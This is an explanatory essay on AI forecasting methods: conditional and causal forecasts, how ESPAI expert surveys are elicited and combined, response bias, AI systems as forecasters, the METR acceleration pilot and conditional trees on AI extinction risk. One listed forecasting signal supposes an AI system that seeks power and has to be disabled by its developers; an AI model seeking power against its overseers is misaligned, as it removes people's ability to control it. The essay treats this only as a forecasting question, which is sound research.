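Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, her unconditional forecast is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 48%. If she had published the 60% and the 25% but not the 10%, readers could work out that her unconditional forecast was between 45% and 70%. From the 60% alone, they could conclude almost nothing about it, because they wouldn't know how likely she thought a slowdown was.

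Forecasts can also be conditional on a scenario, where researchers describe a possible future and ask what else would happen in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on LEAP's tenth round, links rapid AI progress to a ten-year increase in life expectancy, among other benefits. The same formula, with more terms, can combine forecasts for several scenarios if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and if forecasters also say how likely each one is.

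Finally, a forecast can depend on the result of a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether six years' worth of AI progress could happen within two years in the near future. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Evaluators could check such a condition well before anyone knew whether progress had sped up, and forecasters could then see which of their estimates applied.

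### When the condition fails

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails. In that case, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, refund every bet, however poor. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of bets on whether carbon emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law, which are refunded if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score LEAP's 80% in 2100 at the latest, but it can score the dates only if the panel has agreed that AGI exists. Forecasters therefore have less reason to be careful with forecasts that depend on conditions they consider unlikely.

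A forecast can affect whether its condition holds. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes being right about conditions that people can later observe from being right about those they can't, and notes that the forecast may influence which conditions they can observe. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, use their forecast for 2027 to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown. If AI companies took that advice, nobody would find out whether the forecast was right.

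A forecaster can also use a vague condition to excuse a failed forecast. If AI has not replaced human researchers by the end of 2027, people may disagree about whether companies slowed down "substantially". The condition needs a resolution rule as much as the milestone does.

### Observing a condition and bringing it about

Many people want conditional forecasts to help them decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that policymakers can't tell from a bare probability whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how timelines would vary across investment or diplomatic scenarios. But the answer to an ordinary conditional question doesn't show what effect an action would have, because learning that something has happened is different from making it happen.

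Suppose a legislature is considering a law to limit the size of AI training runs, and forecasters want to know how likely some milestone is by 2035. Progress may be fast or slow for technical reasons. Fast progress alarms voters, which makes the law more likely to pass. The table divides 1,000 equally likely futures by outcome.

| Progress | Law | Futures | Milestone arrives by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
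| Fast | Passes | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Fast | Fails | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Slow | Passes | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Slow | Fails | 500 | 50 (10%) |

The law makes the milestone less likely whether progress is fast or slow. Yet the milestone arrives in 185 of the 400 futures with the law (46%) and in only 130 of the 600 without it (22%), because the law is more likely to pass when progress is fast. Progress is fast in three-quarters of the futures with the law and only a sixth of those without it. Fast progress is a confounder, a common cause of both the condition and the outcome, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that the law speeds AI up.

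The law's effect is the difference between the milestone's chance if the law passed in all 1,000 futures and its chance if the law failed in all of them. Since 400 futures are fast and 600 are slow, the chance is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5%, or 27%, if the law passes and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%, or 38%, if it fails. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the standard notation for conditional and interventional probabilities. The 46% is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X is observed, and the 27% is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside. An investor who hears that the law has passed should use the 46%, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs the 27% and the 38%.

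The outcome can also cause the condition. In Dynomight's treaty example, rising emissions might frighten the public into demanding the treaty. Bettors would then give rising emissions a higher probability conditional on the treaty passing, even if they thought the treaty had no effect. Asking only about what happens after the condition is settled removes this problem, but a confounder can still affect both the condition and the outcome.

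In the title of its post on LEAP's tenth round, the institute makes a causal claim about what rapid AI progress "could bring". But a world with rapid AI progress might also be unusually peaceful and prosperous, and spend heavily on medicine. If panelists imagined such a world, some of the ten-year gain in life expectancy would have happened without the AI.

Random choice removes both problems, because a coin toss has no causes in common with the outcome. Dynomight suggests that a decision-maker could roll a 20-sided die and let a coin toss settle the decision if it lands on 20. Otherwise, all bets would be cancelled and the decision-maker would be free to choose. Bettors would then have to predict the decision's effect. A legislature is unlikely to do this with an AI law. Dynomight also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's idea of counting only bets on very close votes, where chance more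 or less decides the result. That would be more practical for an AI law, although a law that passes by one vote may be easier to repeal than one with broad support.

### Adding more conditions

In the example of the AI law, knowing whether progress was fast was enough to recover the causal answer. A post on Astral Codex Ten, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests this might be done on a large scale. A forecaster would take every combination of, say, ten background variables and check whether changing only the policy still changes the outcome. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through. AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, could do it with little effort.

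The calculation is the same as the one for the law. If z stands for one combination of the background variables, then

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over every z, of P(Y | X and z) × P(z).

This is exact if the variables include every confounder and nothing that the policy changes. Dynomight considers a small version of the idea and dislikes it because that requirement is hard, and sometimes impossible, to meet. For the AI law, the size of the largest training run in 2032 would be a bad variable. The law works by limiting training runs, so comparing only futures with equally large runs would hide its effect.

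Adjusting for the right variable can still give misleading estimates if forecasters measure it imperfectly. Suppose they can't observe directly whether progress is fast, and rely on a benchmark that classifies it correctly 80% of the time, with or without the law. Using the benchmark in the formula gives the milestone a 41% chance with the law and a 26% chance without it. These estimates are closer to the true 27% and 38% than the original 46% and 22%, but they still wrongly imply that the law makes the milestone more likely. Adding more variables would help only if they captured what the benchmark misses.

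The method also requires forecasters who are good at conditional questions. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected the systems to improve gradually. At least one company already tries something like the many-variable method, but there are no studies of how well it works.

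Researchers can check a causal forecast about a game by rerunning the game, which they can't do with the real world. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copy a saved game, change one thing, and let both versions continue. In small pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Each of the nine language models they compared made better forecasts of the altered game, on average, with information about the change than without it.

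*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with the same game, had less encouraging results. It tested eleven models on 475 simulated worlds. Most predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but in the main setting all eleven predicted the size of the effect less accurately than a constant guess of "no effect". The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which made little or no difference to the game, as for real ones. Models that were better at ordinary forecasting weren't reliably better at predicting the effects of changes. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at predicting quantities such as a civilisation's economic output, but it was well behind Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of effects.

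Neither experiment tested the many-variable method. Still, a model that changes its forecast whenever it is given a condition will find an effect for a policy that has none, and averaging over 1,024 combinations won't remove an error they all share. Knowledge of how the world works did help. On a scale where always predicting no effect scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of effect sizes scored −0.60 unaided and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. No such manual exists for AI policy. For now, finer conditional forecasts are a useful check on a crude comparison, but they are not good enough evidence that a policy would hasten or delay a milestone.

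### What a report should state

Anyone reporting a conditional forecast should state at least the condition, the probability that it holds, and the spread of the forecast if it does. Two sentences are enough for LEAP's AGI question: one for the chance that the panel agrees before 2100, and one for the median and quartile dates if it does.

Even the shortest summary of a forecast should include its spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising ESPAI's results with a range, from a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, rather than a median year alone. When nobody has estimated the probability of a forecast's condition, a report should say that the probability is unknown, because readers who see only a date will probably treat the condition as certain. ESPAI's HLMI question, for example, did not ask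 respondents how likely science was to continue undisrupted.

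## How forecasts are elicited from experts and combined

ESPAI respondents give three numbers for each milestone, and the organisers combine hundreds of these answers into a single probability curve that crosses 50% in, say, 2047. The organisers must choose how to phrase the question, how to get a full distribution from three numbers, and how to merge the distributions of people who disagree. Some of these choices hardly affect the result, while others move it by decades.

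### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI collects forecasts in two formats. A random half of respondents estimate how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years format). The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). Each person keeps the same format throughout. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early round that the organisers have kept for consistency.

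The format wouldn't matter to a forecaster with settled beliefs, such as Ana, who can read her table of tokens in either direction. Survey respondents are less consistent. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years format and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. The raw answers, set out in Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, show the same gap.

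| Question about HLMI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked to name the year by which there was a 50% chance typically chose one 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities typically gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% only within 40. Answers about narrower milestones also differed depending on the question. About 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier when asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job, but when asked how likely this was by 2043, only about half gave it a chance of 50% or more.

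The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and nobody has established why. The numbers in the question may influence the answers. A list of periods that runs to 40 or 50 years may make 10 years sound very soon. Asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will, which may lead people who doubt this to name a date anyway.

The organisers merge the fixed-year and fixed-probability halves of the survey, which gave a combined HLMI date 24 years away. This is reasonable because there is no good reason to prefer either format. But fixed years alone would have given a date of about 2057, and fixed probabilities alone would have given 2040. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift dates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition of the milestone, and here the two formats differed by 17.

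Comparisons between rounds are safer, since every round has used both question formats. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift in researchers' expectations can't be due to the format.

### From three answers to a curve

Before fitting any curves, the organisers clean the data. A cumulative probability can't fall over time, yet 206 people in the 2023 round gave falling probabilities for at least one milestone. Some of them had probably divided 100% among the periods instead of giving running totals. The organisers removed the 555 affected answers, out of nearly 17,800.

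The survey data include answers of "never", entered as 100 million years, so the mean of the years people named is useless. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Four answers of "never" among the roughly 860 people asked in this format would be enough to produce that mean.

The organisers then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with an adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three answers. Software adjusts these two numbers until the curve passes as close as possible to the three points. The fit works well for the median HLMI answers in the table, because a gamma curve that reaches 10% in year 5 and 50% in year 20 reaches 90% a little after year 50.

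A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match every set of three answers. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20, and 90% within 150. She expects it fairly soon but thinks there could be a very long delay. A gamma curve that matches her first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150, even though she gave a 10% chance to a delay beyond that point.

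ESPAI's method would choose that curve for her because it minimises the squared errors in probability, and the error at year 150 is only ten percentage points. Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into thousands to one. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, and in those the badly fitted answer was always the one for 10% or 90%.

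He recommends measuring the error with log loss instead. If p is the respondent's probability at one of the three points and q is the curve's, the loss is the sum over the points of

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Squared error penalizes a move from 50% to 60% about as much as a move from 90% to 99.98%. Log loss penalizes the second move about 26 times as heavily as the first, because that move turns real doubt into near certainty. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

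Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but most of the individual fits were acceptable to begin with. The choice of curve therefore matters for studying individual respondents but hardly affects the survey's combined date. The organisers still need a curve for each person to merge the two formats, because "30% within 20 years" and "50% after 20 years" can't be averaged directly.

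### Combining people who disagree

An analyst can combine forecasters' curves vertically, by combining the probabilities they give for each year, or horizontally, by combining the years they give for each probability. Suppose Gita is sure a milestone will arrive by 2040, and Hugo is sure it won't arrive before 2050.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
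| Hugo | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 |
| Median of their years | 2045 | 2051 | 2057 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2032 | 2040 | 2070 |

Gita gives the years from 2045 to 2057 no chance, and Hugo gives them less than 25%, so their average is less than 12.5%. In the third row, those years are the middle half of the forecast, so they have a 50% chance. The row looks like the view of one fairly confident person who expects the milestone around 2051, a view that neither Gita nor Hugo holds.

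Averaging the probabilities, called pooling the distributions, preserves the disagreement. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from 2032 to 2070, and the cumulative probability stays at 50% from 2040 to 2050, between Gita's and Hugo's forecasts. This is the right forecast for someone who thinks one of them is right but has no idea which. It can be too spread out if each knows something the other doesn't, because their combined evidence might justify more confidence than either has alone.

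The median of two numbers is the point halfway between them. In a larger group, the median has the advantage of not depending on how extreme the outliers are. With an odd number of people, taking the median probability for each year also gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. For example, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half the group give 2050 at least 30%, and these are the same people who would name 2050 or earlier as their 30% year.

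When a group is split, a small change in its answers can move the median a lot. For the years 2080 and 2100, AI Impacts found that respondents formed two clusters on FAOL, one near 0% and the other near 100%. If 51 people in such a group answer 1% and 50 answer 99%, the median is 1%. If one person switches from 1% to 99%, the median becomes 99%, while the mean only moves from 49.5% to 50.5%.

The average barely distinguishes between small probabilities. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second case. Some researchers prefer to convert probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product), which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But with this method a single answer of 0% makes the group's forecast 0%, and ESPAI has many answers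 of 0% and 100%. An analyst could replace them with less extreme numbers, but the result would then depend largely on which numbers the analyst chose.

### How much the choices moved the 2023 result

The table compares the original method with the one Adamczewski prefers. It shows when each combined forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Milestone | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
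| HLMI | Gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 2110 for FAOL is six years earlier than the date in the journal article, although the method is nominally the same.

The merged forecast takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and almost eight centuries for FAOL. Merging should have widened the spread, since the two sets of answers have 50% dates more than 60 years apart, but the merged forecast uses the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the average. For nearby years, most respondents give low probabilities, and a few high ones pull the average above the median. For distant years, most are nearly certain, and a few doubters pull the average below it. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes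 the group look more confident. Averaging has the opposite effect on FAOL, which doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because an average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the group stay close to zero.

The survey's 80% date for HLMI or FAOL depends heavily on the choice between average and median, for which nobody has a strong argument. Adamczewski is least sure about this choice. He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and says he chose it for convenience.

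He is moderately confident that merging HLMI and FAOL is an improvement, because readers will remember only one number and will choose it themselves if the organisers don't. Of 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey, he found that seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. He points out that the organisers already merge fixed years with fixed probabilities, so they can't object in principle to merging different framings.

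That is a fair reply to the organisers, but the merged date of 2073 still doesn't correspond to any question the respondents were asked. Its position between the HLMI and FAOL dates also depends on giving both questions equal weight. Because 1,714 people had dated HLMI and only 774 had dated FAOL, Adamczewski did this by resampling the FAOL answers. Quoting both dates takes one more line and shows readers how unstable the answers are.

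His most confident recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. The published graphs have a shaded 95% band around the curve. This band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. In the merged forecast, the chance by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

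### Delphi rounds, reasons and payment

Other methods try to improve the answers before anyone combines them. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts first answer alone and anonymously. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons and invites them to revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. The IDEA protocol is similar but adds a discussion between two private estimates.

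If Gita and Hugo took part in a Delphi study, Hugo might move his forecast towards Gita's because he discovered that he had misread the milestone as including robots, because he learned of a recent result she knew about, or because he disliked being the outlier. The group would be better informed only in the first two cases. Anonymity reduces the social pressure, and written reasons help the organiser see why people moved. The evidence that Delphi improves accuracy comes mostly from questions in other subjects whose answers researchers could check, which isn't yet possible for a milestone like HLMI.

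Written reasons are useful even without the extra rounds, especially for a project like LEAP, which is meant to find out why people hold their views. They can also show that someone answered a different question from the one on the form, as at least one LEAP panelist did with the three progress scenarios. As LEAP's short-range questions resolve, they could help show whether writing reasons makes forecasts about AI more accurate.

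One AI survey provides direct evidence about payment, but only about its effect on participation. In 2023 the ESPAI organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the researchers on their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 to complete the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes. Respondents received the same amount however carefully they made their forecasts. Rewarding accuracy gives people a reason to think harder, but it requires questions that will be settled while the forecasters are still around to collect the reward.

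Unlike a repeated panel, which keeps the same respondents from round to round, ESPAI draws a new sample each time, and in 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked whether this expansion could explain the earlier dates. Respondents from the two original venues and those from the new ones differed by about three months on HLMI and about six years on FAOL. The dates had moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively, so the new venues can't account for much of the change.

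### Who answers and who doesn't

In 2023, 15% of the researchers with working email addresses took part in ESPAI. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of any survey with such a low response rate. The reader suspected that many researchers who weren't worried about AI never opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Grace replies in her FAQ that the rate is normal for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. These comparisons show that ESPAI was competently run, but they don't answer the objection, because a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. The answers of the 85% who didn't reply could in principle put the true median almost anywhere.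 As a share of every address the organisers wrote to, responses also fell from 14% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, based on Portfolio.hu's figures for the later round.

Checks on who took part provide better evidence about selection bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people couldn't easily decide whether to reply based on their opinions. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have made up much of the sample.

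The organisers also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Citation counts had no significant effect on forecast HLMI dates, so the shortage of senior researchers probably matters little for those forecasts.

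Where respondents had studied mattered more. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They gave about 39% of the HLMI answers, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise this to about 46%. Because the two groups' forecasts were 11 years apart, that seven-point shift would change the overall date by less than a year. This rough calculation suggests that the known imbalances affect the forecast much less than the question's format does.

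Such checks can find only differences that show up in public records. Two professors of the same age, at the same university and with the same number of citations may have opposite views about AI, and only one of them may bother to reply.

Staff at frontier AI companies are a harder case because the survey can miss them at both the invitation and response stages. Fewer of them are invited because their employers publish less, and researchers in industry as a whole were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Including more frontier staff would probably make the forecast dates earlier. They see unreleased systems, and according to Portfolio.hu, the heads of the leading labs expect much more progress than the median LEAP expert. But executives have a commercial interest in optimism, and their employees may not share their views. Inviting these employees by name and publishing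 their answers separately would show how far they differ from other researchers, which reweighting the existing sample cannot do.

### Baselines in the question

Surveys often tell respondents the current level of a quantity before asking them to forecast it. This prevents uninformed answers, but it can also cause anchoring, in which people start from the number they were given and adjust too little. The effect can be very large for unfamiliar quantities. Grace and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in another way.

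LEAP's eighth round included a question where anchoring is plausible. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The groups differed much more on the year in which the time horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

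If panelists saw the baseline, it may have pulled all three groups towards similar answers. But they may also have agreed because eight months leaves little room for disagreement. Someone who assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months would have answered about 3.4 hours without any anchoring. METR's estimate had already passed 3 hours before the round closed, so the forecasts look too low, but a surprisingly good new model would also make them look too low. To separate these explanations, the institute could show a random half of the panel the latest measurement and the other half a longer history of measurements. If the two halves gave different answers, that would suggest the choice of baseline affects the forecasts.

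### AI systems as forecasters

During 2026, AI systems came close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In quarterly comparisons run by the forecasting site Metaculus from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems every time, by 9 to 20 points on the site's scale. In spring 2026, one AI system ranked 33rd in a Metaculus cup with 1,130 human entrants. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, the trend up to October 2025 suggested that AI systems would match superforecasters around November 2026.

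People who build these systems typically run several models on each question and combine their forecasts. They often adjust the results afterwards if the system's past probabilities were too extreme or too cautious. Using different models matters because averaging many runs of the same model reduces random variation but not systematic error.

AI forecasters could make some of the problems with surveys much easier to study. An organiser could give a model the same milestone in both formats, with five baselines and under both the "tasks" and "occupations" headings, without tiring anyone or paying $50 each time. This would measure how consistent the model is, but it wouldn't necessarily show why people are inconsistent, since wording may affect a model differently.

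Success in these contests is weaker evidence about long-range or conditional forecasts. Quarterly contests use questions that are settled within months, but nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI. AI systems also did worse on conditional questions in the tests described earlier. A model's training data probably included the published surveys, so if it gives HLMI a 50% chance by the 2040s, it may partly be repeating ESPAI. Analysts therefore shouldn't average its answer with the survey's as if the two were independent.

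## Forecasts conditional on a test result

AI systems already do part of the research at leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how informed observers interpret this trend. Some see it as evidence that fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. More evidence won't settle the dispute if each side can interpret it to support its existing view.

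One remedy is to ask forecasters, before a test takes place, how likely they think a milestone is and how likely they would consider it if the test gave a particular result. Once the result is known, anyone can look up how much the forecasters said it would change their estimates.

### The arithmetic of a signal

Suppose a consumer group plans to test kitchen robots in 50 unfamiliar kitchens at the end of 2027. Ana gave her robot a 10% chance of going on sale by 2030. She thinks some robot has a 20% chance of passing the test, and says a pass would raise her forecast to 30%.

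These three numbers determine a fourth. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 include a pass, and Ana's robot arrives by 2030 in six of those. It arrives in ten futures altogether, so the other four must be among the 80 without a pass. If no robot passes, her forecast should fall to 4/80, or 5%. With Y for the outcome and S for the signal, the general formula is

P(Y given not S) = [P(Y) − P(Y given S) × P(S)] / [1 − P(S)].

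If a pass would make Ana more confident, a failure must make her less confident. The formula also rules out some answers. If she had said that a pass would raise her forecast to 60%, the robot would arrive in 12 of the futures with a pass, more than the 10 she allowed in total.

### The METR pilot

The pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used this approach to forecast whether six years' worth of AI progress could happen within two. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2025 with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The study measured progress in effective compute, which grows fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance. The pace would count as having tripled if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year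 period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

No single benchmark can fairly compare two models of very different ability, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value.

Participants forecast this tripling both unconditionally and on the assumption that AI had achieved certain results by 2027.

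| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

RE-Bench made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027. One participant also pointed out that speeding up research takes novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark doesn't seem to capture well.

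A positive result on the month-long projects would do much more to reduce the gap between the groups' medians, cutting it from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but the figures support this only if the answer is yes. If both groups thought a positive result had a one-in-four chance, then by the formula, a negative result would leave the experts' median at about 20% and the superforecasters' at about 5%, a gap slightly wider than the original one.

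With 18 participants, even the positive case is only suggestive. Three of the eight experts could have raised their forecasts from 30% to 90% without changing their group's median. METR warns that some of the combined figures are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and that the experts don't represent AI specialists as a whole. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently. The pilot is better evidence about which tests are worth developing than about how likely acceleration is.

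The experts and superforecasters agreed about the pace of progress but disagreed about its consequences. Both groups estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap remained. In their written reasons, the experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this and doubted that AGI would have such effects.

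### Choosing the signals

METR began with a few tests and asked what each would show. An earlier project started from an outcome and looked for the most informative signals of it. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees, diagrams in which each branch is an event that would change the probability of a final outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and applies it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

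The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then suggested events, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. A separate team turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The researchers used these results to choose 11 questions for closer study. Most had scored well with one group or the other, but the researchers picked two at random from the lower half to check the filter. They also added two popular questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the main survey, they asked superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question, and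 the software prompted anyone who gave impossible answers, like Ana's 60%, to revise them.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move her forecast. They define the distance between an old probability p and a new one q as

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The value of a signal is the average distance over its two possible results:

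P(S) × D(P(Y given S), P(Y)) + P(not S) × D(P(Y given not S), P(Y)).

Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so the researchers divide this by the value of learning the outcome, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The result is the share of Ana's uncertainty that she expects the signal to remove. The table compares the kitchen test with two other signals she might consider.

| Signal | Chance of the signal | Robot by 2030, if it occurs | Robot by 2030, if not | Uncertainty removed |
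|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot passes the kitchen test | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| A hotel chain orders a million robots | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| A robot loads a dishwasher in a laboratory | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The hotel order would be the most dramatic news, but it is so unlikely that Ana expects to learn less from watching for it than from the kitchen test. The dishwasher test has the same weakness as RE-Bench because she already expects the robot to succeed.

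### Which signals ranked highest

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The next table shows the average share of uncertainty each group expected some of the signals to remove.

| Signal | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
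| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable a costly AI system that has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Before 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in a broad exam | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts think AI is hard to make safe, and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
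| By 2070, there is no AGI that experts consider safely aligned with human aims | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The question about people losing access to services ranked first among the 2030 questions for both groups. It ranked first among the superforecasters because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which produced a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%, which would have put the question behind four others for 2030. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

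The evidence for the method as a whole is slightly stronger. For 2030, the superforecasters found the interview-based questions nine times as informative on average as popular questions from forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference. But this measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether their forecasts would become more accurate.

The groups also disagreed about what some signals would mean. The superforecasters gave the exam milestone a 53% chance, but on average reaching it would not have changed their forecast of extinction. If there were no safely aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would think extinction about 1.5 times as likely, while the superforecasters would think it slightly less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind. Asking forecasters in advance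 reveals such disagreements before the result arrives.

Signals can also overlap, so forecasters can't multiply their effects. Seven superforecasters therefore considered all 16 combinations of four high-ranking events. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

### Estimating risk at successive benchmark levels

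A benchmark score can take many values, whereas a single signal has only two outcomes. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about several levels of the same test. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in creating and deploying malware, assuming it had already got in through a deceptive email. The baseline chance without AI was 25%.

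The test was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one its AI system could solve.

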